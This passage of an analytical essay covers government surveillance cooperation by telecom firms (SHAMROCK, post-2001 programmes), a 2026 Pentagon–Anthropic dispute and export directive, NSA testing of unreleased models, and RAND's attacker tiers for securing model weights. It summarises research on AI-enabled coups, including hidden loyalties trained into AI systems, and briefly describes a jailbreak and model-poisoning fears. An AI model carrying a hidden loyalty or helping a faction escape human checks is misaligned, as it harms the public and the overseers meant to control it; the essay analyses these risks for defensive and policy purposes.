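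The executives kept asking for protection. In December 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA that they would not face federal prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The following June the Defense Department tried to have section 605 amended. A Senate committee approved the change in private, but the department's representative didn't want a debate on the Senate floor, and the bill went no further. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949, and the companies don't seem to have asked for them again. They never asked whether the government was reading their American customers' telegrams.

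The NSA, which took over the SHAMROCK programme in 1952, said the original aim was to get the encrypted telegrams of certain foreign targets. At first the telegrams came on paper tape and microfilm, and there were probably too many for staff to select by content. Then RCA switched to magnetic tape for its own business reasons, and by 1964 the NSA could search the messages by computer. *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, a memoir by Snider, the Senate investigator who uncovered the programme, says the NSA searched for names on a "watch list", which by 1973 included 600 Americans, some of them active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. The companies had agreed to a much less intrusive kind of search and did not know they had made this one possible.

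The Church Committee estimated that in later years NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. RCA and ITT supplied nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union supplied only the messages of certain foreign targets and everything sent to one country. The committee found no sign that any company received money or favours in return.

Few people at the NSA ran the programme either. The director, the deputy director and one lower-level manager were responsible for it, and only two people held the manager's job in 23 years. From 1966 the CIA rented the NSA an office in Manhattan, disguised as a television tape-processing company, for copying the tapes. An executive at Western Union's successor company came across the NSA's microfilm machine in the transmission room and asked what it was for. The courier said he was from the Defense Department and didn't know the basis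 for the arrangement.

The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. The NSA said the programme no longer produced much of value and the risk of exposure had grown. That November the committee published the companies' names over President Ford's objections, and customers sued. Louis Tordella, the NSA's former deputy director, had told Snider that exposure would discourage companies from helping for years to come. Snider concluded much later that the relationships had survived, though lawyers were more involved and officials now put agreements in writing.

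### The warrantless programme after 2001

According to a leaked 2009 working draft by the NSA Inspector General, which identifies companies only by letter, two large companies contacted the NSA after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked how they could help. On 4 October, President Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications inside the United States without court orders. Four days later, the agency told its staff who dealt with companies A, B and C to seek cooperation from officials there who held top-secret clearances. All three agreed within days, and together they gave the NSA access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the country.

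The NSA told the companies that taking part was voluntary. By the end of 2006 it had also sent them 147 letters stating that the programme was lawful and that the president had authorised it. Companies A, B and C began collecting before the first letters arrived. Two of them also supplied records of whom their customers called, both internationally and long-distance within the United States.

Lawyers had more influence than in 1945. Company E's chief executive agreed in February 2002 to supply call records, but its general counsel eventually decided against it. Company F's chief executive reportedly agreed too, but the company did not take part because it feared liability. Company G's general counsel wanted an outside opinion, and the NSA gave up because the risk of telling another person seemed to outweigh the value of the company's help. Company C had taken part for more than a year and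 a half before it asked the Attorney General for a written opinion in June 2003. It received a letter that called the request for its help lawful and directed it to comply.

In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the programme's bulk collection of data about internet communications broke the law. The White House counsel signed that month's authorisation in place of the Attorney General, and the NSA told the companies this in its letters. The president stopped the bulk internet collection two weeks later, and it resumed in July under a court order. But companies A, B and C kept supplying phone calls without warrants until January 2007.

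Some employees without clearances noticed signs of the cooperation. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T in San Francisco, told Democracy Now! that the NSA came to his office to interview the one technician who wasn't in the union, and that only this colleague was allowed to work in a new room at another site. When Klein moved to that site in 2003, he found that the internet cables he looked after also ran to a splitter cabinet beside the room, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'*.

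Scientific American's *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"* describes leaked documents showing that AT&T installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its American internet hubs. One document includes a reminder to NSA staff to be polite on visits, because "This is a partnership, not a contractual relationship."

### Qwest's refusal

In May 2006 USA Today reported that Qwest, a Denver telephone company, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records. According to the newspaper's sources, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to take the proposal to the surveillance court, and the agency declined. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time, confirmed the refusal in a statement carried by CBS News. Nacchio had concluded that the requests violated telecommunications privacy law.

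Nacchio later alleged that the NSA first approached Qwest on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks, and that the government withdrew a $200 million contract after the company declined. The Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged* reports that he made the claim while appealing an insider trading conviction, to support his argument that he had expected the contract when he sold his shares. The trial judge had ruled the matter irrelevant to the charges. Qwest's refusal is better supported than the alleged retaliation, which rests on Nacchio's word. He had a strong interest in making the allegation, and the government kept the details of the request secret.

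A company that refuses to cooperate protects at least the calls its own customers make to one another, but it does little to stop a programme that already includes the three largest carriers of international calls.

### Immunity

After The New York Times revealed the warrantless programme in December 2005, customers filed more than forty lawsuits against phone companies, seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in total. The government argued that even which companies had helped was a state secret, so companies couldn't present a valid defence or prove that they had refused to help.

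Congress ended most of the lawsuits against the companies in July 2008 by granting retroactive immunity. *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Liu, 2008) explains that a judge must dismiss a case if "substantial evidence" supports the Attorney General's certification that the company either gave no help or had written assurances that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity against a constitutional challenge in *Hepting, et al. v. AT&T Corp., et al* (2011). The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in October 2012, which left the dismissal of 33 lawsuits in place (Insurance Journal, 2012).

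The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007) makes the case for immunity. The committee had read the letters and concluded that companies had relied on them in good faith after an extraordinary attack. It feared that companies facing ruinous lawsuits would refuse lawful requests. Senator Russ Feingold objected that giving companies a "get out of jail free" card would encourage them to ignore the law.

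The committee called the immunity a one-time response and expected companies to insist on the proper legal documents from then on. That expectation may be too hopeful. An executive who studies the episode could reasonably conclude that a reassuring letter from a senior official is enough protection, since Congress accepted that.

### Where the limits on domestic spying held

Section 605 and other rules should have prevented both programmes. The National Security Act of 1947 denied the CIA police powers and "internal security functions". The NSA had no charter from Congress, but from 1958 its directives excluded "unencrypted written communications". The agency read this as a ban on opening mail that did not apply to telegrams.

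Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, partly because of the Church Committee's findings. The act created the surveillance court and generally required its approval for electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. It also made the act and the criminal wiretap statute the "exclusive means" for such surveillance. Companies that obeyed a court order under the act could not be sued for doing so. The Bush administration argued that the president's constitutional powers and Congress's 2001 authorisation to use force allowed him to bypass the act. Immunity ended the lawsuits against the phone companies before the courts could settle that question.

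The rules did restrain the agencies in some cases. In February 1973, the CIA withdrew from a scheme to monitor calls about drug deals because it amounted to law enforcement. That August, it gave up the Manhattan office after its general counsel objected to operating inside the country at all. The Attorney General questioned the watch lists that autumn, and the NSA stopped using them. But for at least 13 years, CIA employees had worked full-time, without NSA supervision, in NSA files that covered about 75,000 Americans.

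In each of these cases, the rule took effect when a lawyer with the standing to object learned of the activity, which could take decades. Secrecy also kept the surveillance court from acting as a check on the later programme. Until the newspaper story, only two successive chief judges and one law clerk at the court knew of it, and officials briefed them but never asked for a ruling. Inspectors general from five agencies later found that the programme had received too little legal review at the start and that its usefulness was unclear, according to press coverage reproduced in Nancy Pelosi's office's *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009).

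### Who could open the door at an AI developer

There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has made an arrangement like SHAMROCK. Developers publish little about which employees have access to what, though some of this can be inferred from how the work is done.

A chief executive can approve access but probably can't copy anything without help. An administrator of the systems that store conversations might be able to create an extra account that reads them, without anyone's approval. The few engineers who move the weights between data centres might also be able to copy them without approval, unless the developer requires several people to approve each copy. A cloud partner's staff might be able to read conversations or copy the weights without the developer's knowledge.

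The law also treats customers' conversations and model weights differently. The conversations probably fall under privacy statutes, so a company that volunteers them could be sued, as the phone companies were. The weights belong to the developer, so its leaders can generally share them with their own government, including under a classified contract that most of their staff may not see.

Copying conversations on SHAMROCK's scale would be hard to spot, because 5,000 a day would take up only about 50 megabytes. Staff who review software changes or look into unfamiliar accounts are the most likely to notice, as Yahoo's security team did when it found the email scanner. They might accept an innocent explanation, though. Developers do real work for defence and intelligence customers, so a system that only cleared employees can enter is not suspicious in itself.

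A secret arrangement is much more likely to be exposed when more people know of it. If each person who knows has a 10% chance of exposing it (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does so is 88% with twenty people and 27% with three. This calculation assumes that people decide independently. The telegraph companies' managers didn't, because each assumed that someone senior had settled the legal question years before.

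Hiring former intelligence officers could make secret cooperation either easier or harder. These officers know how agencies recruit and what a proper legal request looks like, so they may be the first to notice that one is missing. Company F brought a former NSA lawyer to its meeting with the agency as independent counsel, asked for a letter from the Attorney General and ultimately did not take part, though the lawyer's advice is not on record. But the NSA reached companies A, B and C through cleared officials it already dealt with, and the companies agreed within days. Someone with a clearance may also have a legal duty to keep a secret from their own chief executive. These possibilities don't justify suspecting a particular employee, but they are a reason for a developer to make sure that at least one senior lawyer and one security engineer can inspect every restricted system.

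### Officials who use AI to escape democratic control

SHAMROCK and its successor gave officials information, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that privileged access to advanced AI could give a small group the means to seize power. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

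*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI could weaken this check by doing this work while obeying only the leader. Someone could also train a hidden loyalty into systems that the state then adopts, such as military robots that pass their security tests. Or a few officials could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to gain power gradually, until they were strong enough for a coup.

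Secret cooperation would help most with the last of these. An official and an executive could agree on early use of an unreleased model, and colleagues might take it for an ordinary classified project. The NSA needed couriers, sorters and analysts to process 150,000 telegrams a month. A language model could read that many messages in an afternoon, so fewer people would be involved who could object or talk to a journalist.

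One objection is that established democracies already have checks that make such a plot unlikely to succeed. Legislatures control money, courts can rule against the government, and rival agencies watch one another. The record partly supports this. Justice Department lawyers refused to endorse part of the warrantless surveillance programme, a newspaper exposed the rest, and Qwest refused to cooperate. Officials abused their power by spying on protesters under SHAMROCK, but they still left office when they lost elections. A faction might also struggle to keep a capability to itself. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that rival developers will soon match the model, but warns that this would also let more small groups attack important computer systems.

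The objection's weakness is that exposure can take years. The public learned of SHAMROCK after thirty years and of the warrantless programme after four. Courts and legislatures can still limit a surveillance programme that late, but they may not be able to undo a coup. However, a coup must eventually come into the open, and then everyone whose obedience it needs can refuse. This check remains strong because armies and ministries still consist mostly of people. It will weaken if governments give the work of soldiers and officials to AI systems faster than they learn to test those systems for hidden loyalties.

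Davidson and colleagues recommend running such tests, enforcing rules against misuse, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want developers to share their most capable systems with multiple stakeholders, so that no faction has exclusive access to them. Sharing access conflicts with ordinary security, since every extra institution with access gives an allied service more employees to recruit and more computers to break into.

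## Open control of developers by their own government

A home government can also get what it wants from a developer through its ordinary powers over business. It buys the developer's products, controls its exports and tests its models, so officials have many ways to bargain with the developer or threaten it. In 2026 the American government used these powers in a contract dispute with Anthropic, an export order against the company, and tests of unreleased models about which it has said little.

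### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the military typed into the model.

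In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, objected to a supplier having a veto over military operations.

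At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If the company refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon would be calling Claude too risky to use while also treating it as essential.

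Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, had written the day before. On 4 March, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating.

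The boycott gave the Pentagon far more leverage than the contract did, and a smaller developer might well have signed. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, whereas the company told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government offered no evidence against that estimate.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which Congress requires companies to challenge in different courts. One, section 3252 of the military code, dates from 2010 and concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin ruled in California on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit that description. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism of the government, and had given the company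 no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

By then the government had dropped its main technical argument. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Government lawyers then argued that the company might poison a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

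The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation made under it. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

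Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the 2018 act as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer wants. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that the act's wording, which includes "sabotage", points to deceptive conduct and doesn't cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would likewise have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or be labelled a threat.

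Lin's ruling blocks the boycott and the order to federal agencies, but the designation under the 2018 act still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse thinks it probably will, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

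Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the blacklisting. By August the agency was testing the model's ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). This makes it hard to believe that the whole department saw Anthropic as a saboteur.

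The Pentagon's case against Anthropic closely resembles the case for treating a friendly government as a potential attacker. The Pentagon had no evidence of sabotage, so it relied on what the company would be able to do and on a loss of trust. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. If that reasoning is sound, a developer can fairly apply it to a government that controls the developer's exports and wants its unreleased models.

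### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department to suspend all access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of American export controls of its kind.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, reports that the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. It essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Officials had given the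 company only verbal evidence.

Cyber Security News (2026) attributes the concern to Amazon executives and NSA reviewers. Officials also had a more general reason to worry. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". Tom's Hardware adds that the journalist who first reported the remark later clarified that this happened in an authorised test using Mythos alongside other tools. Even with that clarification, and although Warner's account is second-hand, the result would have alarmed any government. But it doesn't show that the Fable jailbreak gave the public anything similar to what Mythos gave authorised testers.

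The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". As a result, foreign researchers who had helped build the models could no longer use them. An order like this could disrupt research as well as sales at a developer with many foreign staff, without any attack on its servers.

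Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it cut off Americans as well. It asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, Defense One reports.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of American organisations. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had "worked with the US government to address risks" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, and the company began restoring wider access the next day (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026).

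The controls ended after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk. American Companies reports that a new filter blocked the flagged technique in more than 99% of tests. A problem that a filter could solve in under three weeks was probably narrow, as Anthropic had said. The promise to cooperate may outlast the filter, because a company that has just lost its best products for 18 days has a strong reason to agree to the government's next request.

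Anthropic accepted in its statement that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some investors and executives wanted something similar. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but complains of "a moving target". Siméon Campos, a founder, warns that developers could game any tests the rules relied on.

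### Tests of unreleased models

An executive order of June 2026 set up a testing programme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The programme is voluntary, and the order explicitly forbids a compulsory licence for new models, according to Defense One. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other agencies. The director also decides when to share the results with developers, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The tests are classified, so a company might hand over a model and not learn how it scored.

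The NSA, which runs these tests, sees a model that is good at breaking into networks as both a danger to the public and a tool it wants to use. A presidential memorandum from the same month was meant to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications" (quoted in Forrest, 2026). It required intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had shared an unreleased model.

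On 6 December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime". According to his report, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It also asked for the pause in cryptography research, though it is unclear whether every developer complied. VandeHei thought this was good governance. He did not name the models or his sources. If "several" includes Fable 5 and Mythos 5, part of the claim was already public.

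A voluntary programme should not be able to reject anything. The developers may have agreed to hold back the models, or officials may have used other powers. After June, officials would hardly have needed to mention export controls, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic.

On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down, but DiMolfetta noted that it left open whether it had asked for a pause. The agency added, in a statement quoted by Lotz, that its collaboration lets companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". It didn't mention rejected models or explain what legal authority anyone would have had to reject them. The Straits Times reported that the agency did not immediately answer Reuters' request for further comment.

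The denial and the report could both be true. Delaying a finished model doesn't necessarily slow research, and pausing one field doesn't slow the rest. VandeHei also attributed the rejections and the request for a pause to the administration, so they might have come from another office. The government has probably held up at least one model besides Anthropic's two, but the evidence is a single report with no named sources.

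### What each power gives the state

Early testing lets the government learn a model's abilities and weak points in advance without needing a copy of the weights. If the government tests the model through the developer's own service, the developer can record the queries and end access. The developer has much less control once the model is on the government's own machines.

A veto gives the government time to repair its systems, or to use a model that nobody else has yet. But if Chinese models are about 90 days behind, as some estimates suggest, holding back an American model for 30 days uses up a third of that lead, at least for everyone outside the government. The export order worked as a veto on models that were already on sale. The Straits Times reports that the NSA is also considering limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Such limits would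 let the agency influence how a released model behaves for every customer.

An agency with access to a model can use it for its own work, such as sorting intercepted messages or planning an attack on a network. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over contract terms that Anthropic couldn't enforce by technical means. Such terms can still matter, because a written prohibition gives an official a reason to refuse an order, and a court or a whistleblower can compare it with what happened. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" leaves only the law as a limit, and the government often interprets surveillance law in secret.

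Possessing the weights gives a state the most control, because it frees the state from the developer's limits, even after the contract ends. No official appears to have publicly demanded the weights in any of the three episodes. The Pentagon may still be fairly close to having them, since Anthropic can't access or shut down the copies of Claude on military systems, though whether anyone there could copy the weights depends on how the Pentagon's contractors set up the machines. But the D.C. Circuit observed that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", so even with the weights it would need the developer for the next version.

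### Oversight or attack

Many people would reject the idea that any of this resembles an attack. Voters can choose and remove their government, but not the executives who decide when to release a model that can break into classified systems. Someone has to be able to stop a dangerous product, and the NSA is one of the few organisations with the staff to test one properly. A developer that treats inspectors as intruders will also end up answering only to its owners. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" was part of a campaign that Lin found unlawful, but the principle behind it has wide support, and Anthropic accepts much of it.

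The opposing argument begins with the risk that someone steals the government's copy of the model. A thief who breaks into an agency's network gets the same file as one who breaks into the developer's, however good the agency's reasons for holding it. The NSA lost control of EternalBlue, a hacking tool it had strong reasons to guard. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 5% chance each year of losing its weights to a thief. If the government holds a second, equally well-protected copy, the chance that at least one is stolen rises to almost 10%. If the government deletes its copy after 30 days, the chance is about 5.4%.

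Officials can also use their access for purposes that nobody approved, as the NSA did with the telegrams it collected under SHAMROCK. Elections don't prevent this if voters never hear of it, and a developer's foreign customers can't vote in them.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns who is entitled to access and the other concerns what can go wrong with it. A legitimate inspection can still create a copy that someone steals. For a developer's security staff, the useful question is how well the access is limited. Four tests help answer it: whether the access is legal, whether anyone outside the agency can review it, who knows about it, and how far it extends.

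Legality is a natural first test of government control, but a limited one. Hegseth's designation of Anthropic was unlawful under one statute and lawful under another. The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK accepted officials' assurances in place of a law, and so did some phone companies after 2001. A developer told that a demand is legal should at least ask which statute applies and who has confirmed it. The reported rejections of unreleased models have a weak claim to legality, because the only public framework for the tests forbids compulsory approval.

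Outside review helps a developer only if it comes soon enough. Judge Lin suspended the boycott within weeks and kept it suspended for more than five months before her final ruling, so Anthropic kept its business. Negotiation ended the export order after 18 days, too soon for a court to have reached a considered judgment. If the NSA tells a developer to hold back a model, the developer has no known outside body to appeal to.

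The NSA has good reason to keep test results secret, because a list of ways around a model's safeguards would help criminals. The government seems to have much less reason to hide from the public how many models it has held back, and for how long. Outsiders could challenge the government's reasoning for the June directive because Anthropic told its customers about it within hours, but they can't do the same for a model whose name they don't know.

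The scope of access covers which models the government gets, how long it has them, and what it may do with them. Thirty days of testing for hacking ability is a fairly narrow scope. Terms such as "all the models" and "all lawful uses" are broader. If a test copy stays on an agency's servers after the testing ends, the government's access is no longer limited to testing.

A demand that passes these tests is a matter for a developer's lawyers and managers, and its security staff need only make sure that the model is well protected wherever it goes. Access that nobody outside the agency can review or even know about belongs in the security plan. The developer may have no right to refuse such access, but it should plan for the same kinds of harm that a break-in could cause. The June directive belongs in the plan too, because a developer needs to know how it would keep running and keep its models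 secure if a letter arrived on a Friday evening and its foreign engineers were locked out.

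## How security plans for AI developers define the state attacker

A security team that plans for attacks by states will probably start from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that RAND (2024) wrote for frontier developers and policymakers. Other security plans have since borrowed its five tiers of attacker and five levels of protection. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier developers and six government specialists in information security. *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. RAND included a method if it found evidence of someone using it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

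### Five tiers of attacker

The tiers grade an operation by the people, time and money behind it.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
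| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, human spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

RAND says that security levels SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" attackers, or most attackers, in the tier with the same number. It is more cautious about SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations".

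The definitions don't depend on the attacker's aims or alliances. The NSA and GCHQ therefore belong in the top tiers because, like China's services, they have the staff, the money and access built up over decades. RAND illustrates how large state operations can be with American figures, including a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

The tiers describe operations, and one country can run operations at several tiers. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. At full budget, one OC5 operation costs as much as a hundred OC4 operations. An ally that can buy access to a model would rarely give up that much other spying to steal it, so developers worried about allied intelligence services should mostly expect OC4 operations.

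Measuring an attack by the effort it takes works badly for a home government. A secret order for a customer's records might take an official and a lawyer a few days, which would put it in OC1, the level that includes hobbyists, although only a state can issue one. The definitions of OC4 and OC5 mention "legal cover" among the resources a state can draw on, but they don't describe a state that uses the law itself to gain access.

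Intent enters the analysis at one point. The experts scored the feasibility of each of the 38 methods for each tier from 1 to 5, and the score was supposed to reflect whether the attacker would be "willing to move forward with executing it", given the costs and risks. That willingness should depend heavily on who is attacking. An ally would be very unlikely to storm a data centre in Virginia, while the American government could send federal agents with a warrant. But each tier gets one score per method, based on the most capable attacker in it, so a hostile state, an ally and the home government all get the same score.

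### Covert theft by a foreign nation

Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes "an attempt by a foreign nation to surreptitiously exfiltrate model weights". This is RAND's clearest statement about which states it had in mind, and it comes in chapter 5, at the end of a list of reasons why its estimates may be too low. RAND then warns that developers will have "a significantly harder time securing their weights" than the report implies if they are in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil.

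The first sentence assumes that the attacker is a foreign nation, that it acts surreptitiously, and that it steals weights. A friendly government can fall outside any of these assumptions. An allied intelligence service that tries to steal weights is still covered because it is foreign, but a home government isn't. Compelled access isn't surreptitious in the ordinary sense if the company's lawyers have read the order. And an agency that reads customers' conversations or changes a model isn't stealing weights. RAND says elsewhere that it left out threats to a model's integrity and availability, as well as the security of training data and source code, though it acknowledges that these matter.

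The warning about services that operate at home names no country, and it could apply to the United States as well as to authoritarian states. SHAMROCK, which secretly copied telegrams, and the warrantless surveillance programme after 2001 both ran inside the country. If that history brings the United States under the warning, it covers nearly every developer that the report was written for. RAND doesn't say how much harder such a developer's task becomes or which extra measures would help, and the warning doesn't change any tier or level.

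The word "foreign" isn't used consistently either. In the figure that defines the tiers, OC4 includes "many foreign intelligence agencies across the world", but the chapter on security levels describes the same tier as including "many intelligence agencies across the world". The second wording clearly covers a developer's own government. Under the first, which agencies count depends on the reader's country, since the NSA is foreign to Mistral, a French company.

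Two passages come closer to compelled access. One of the 38 methods is "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of a company's executives knowingly let an outsider in, often for money and often in secret. The only example is Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic with court authorisation. The example fits oddly, because a company that obeys a court hasn't approved the access in the usual sense. The list has no separate entry for legal orders.

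The other passage concerns "break glass" access, an emergency way past a system's normal controls. Experts told RAND that even in well-defended systems, a few people, perhaps in a company's legal department or in law enforcement, may hold such access for administrative or legal reasons. RAND was particularly concerned that an intruder would hijack this access, because it can bypass most other defences and some of the people who hold it aren't technical. A developer that builds a quick way to answer government requests creates the same kind of weak point, which both the intended government and a hostile state could use.

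### Counting the examples

Appendix A gives real cases for most of the 38 methods, so readers can check whose operations RAND used as evidence. The count below includes an item if the appendix's main text names the state concerned. It covers allegations and suspicions, excludes footnotes, and counts repeated items once.

| State named | Items | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | EternalBlue; the CIA's Vault 7 hacking tools; the process for deciding whether to disclose zero-days; early knowledge of differential cryptanalysis; Dual_EC; suspected weaknesses in standard elliptic curves; possible trapdoors in a common key-exchange method; the short DES key; long experience with signals that leak from electronic equipment; listening in on an Egyptian cipher machine; a border search of a NASA employee's phone; Carnivore |
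| United States and Germany | 1 | Crypto AG |
| China | 10 | Zero-days used by the Hafnium group; a law on reporting software flaws to the state; reuse of an NSA exploit; copying an American commerce secretary's laptop; altered computer hardware; Huawei and ZTE; the theft of US government personnel files; two bribed US Navy sailors; threats against exiles; an engineer at Motorola |
| Russia or the Soviet Union | 5 | A suspected backdoor in Russia's cryptographic hash standard (a method of fingerprinting data); laser microphones; threats to Ukrainian officers' families; the spies Marcus Klingberg and Kim Philby |
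| Cuba | 1 | The spy Ana Montes |
| Myanmar | 1 | Soldiers seizing data centres during the 2021 coup |

That makes 13 items for the United States and its allies and 17 for everyone else. The first count is a little high because four of the American items describe no operation against anyone: the disclosure process, the early knowledge of differential cryptanalysis (which the NSA used to strengthen DES), the trapdoors that someone could have planted, and the general history of leaking signals. Without them the count is 9 to 17, and the American and allied share falls from 43% to about 35%.

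The rule also leaves out famous attacks that are listed in the appendix without a culprit. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, appears three times with no country given. Both it and the spying program Flame are widely attributed to the United States and Israel, and adding them would bring the first total to 15. But the usual attributions would also add at least ten cases to the second total, including NotPetya, SolarWinds and the hack of the Democratic National Committee (Russia), WannaCry and the Sony hack (North Korea), and Operation Aurora (China). The share would then be just over a third, about the same as under the stricter count.

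These totals don't measure how often each country spies. Much of what the public knows about American operations comes from the Snowden and Vault 7 leaks, and no comparable leak has exposed most other services. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

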